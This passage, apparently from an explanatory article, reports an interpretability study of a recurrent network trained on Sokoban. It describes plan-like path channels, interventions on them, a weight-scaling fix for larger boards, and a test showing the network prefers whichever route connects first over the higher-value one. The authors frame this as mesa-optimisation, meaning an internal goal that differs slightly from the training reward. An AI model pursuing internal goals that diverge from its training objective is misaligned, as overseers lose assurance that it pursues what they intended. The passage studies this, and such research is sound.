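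Other interventions tested how the plan changes. In one, the researchers made the negative activity at obstacles positive. In long-term channels, neighbouring parts of the plan that would otherwise have faded then survived in 85.1 per cent of cases. In short-term channels they survived in 48.9 per cent, perhaps because negative activity there has other uses. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the competing channels left both routes active.

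The account also led to a successful fix. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and the activity faded on much larger boards before the two ends of the plan could meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve a 40-by-40 version of a level it had previously failed. Larger multipliers could leave the plan stuck in a loop.

### Plan or value

The path channels resemble value in some ways. Targets produce positive activity and obstacles produce negative activity, both spread along possible routes, and the network selects the route with the stronger activity. The channels would also correlate with value during play. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, and placing the last box earns 11 points in total. Without discounting, the remaining reward is 10 points when ten steps are left and 10.5 when five are left. The remaining plan meanwhile gets shorter,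 so its total activity could track value closely even if it represented only the route.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished the two by starting the network with two unfinished routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. A good value estimate would be higher for the shorter route because each step carries a penalty, but the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to choose whichever route connects first, which is normally the shorter one. The test used one specially designed level, but correlations from ordinary play could hardly have revealed the difference.

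Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of mesa-optimisation, since it builds and compares plans internally and its preference differs slightly from the training reward. The evidence of internal search is much stronger here than in the bandit networks, because the researchers traced how the network extends and discards possible routes. Four more training runs produced similar channels and connections. The explanation doesn't yet cover how the network decides when to leave one box and move another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the whole plan.
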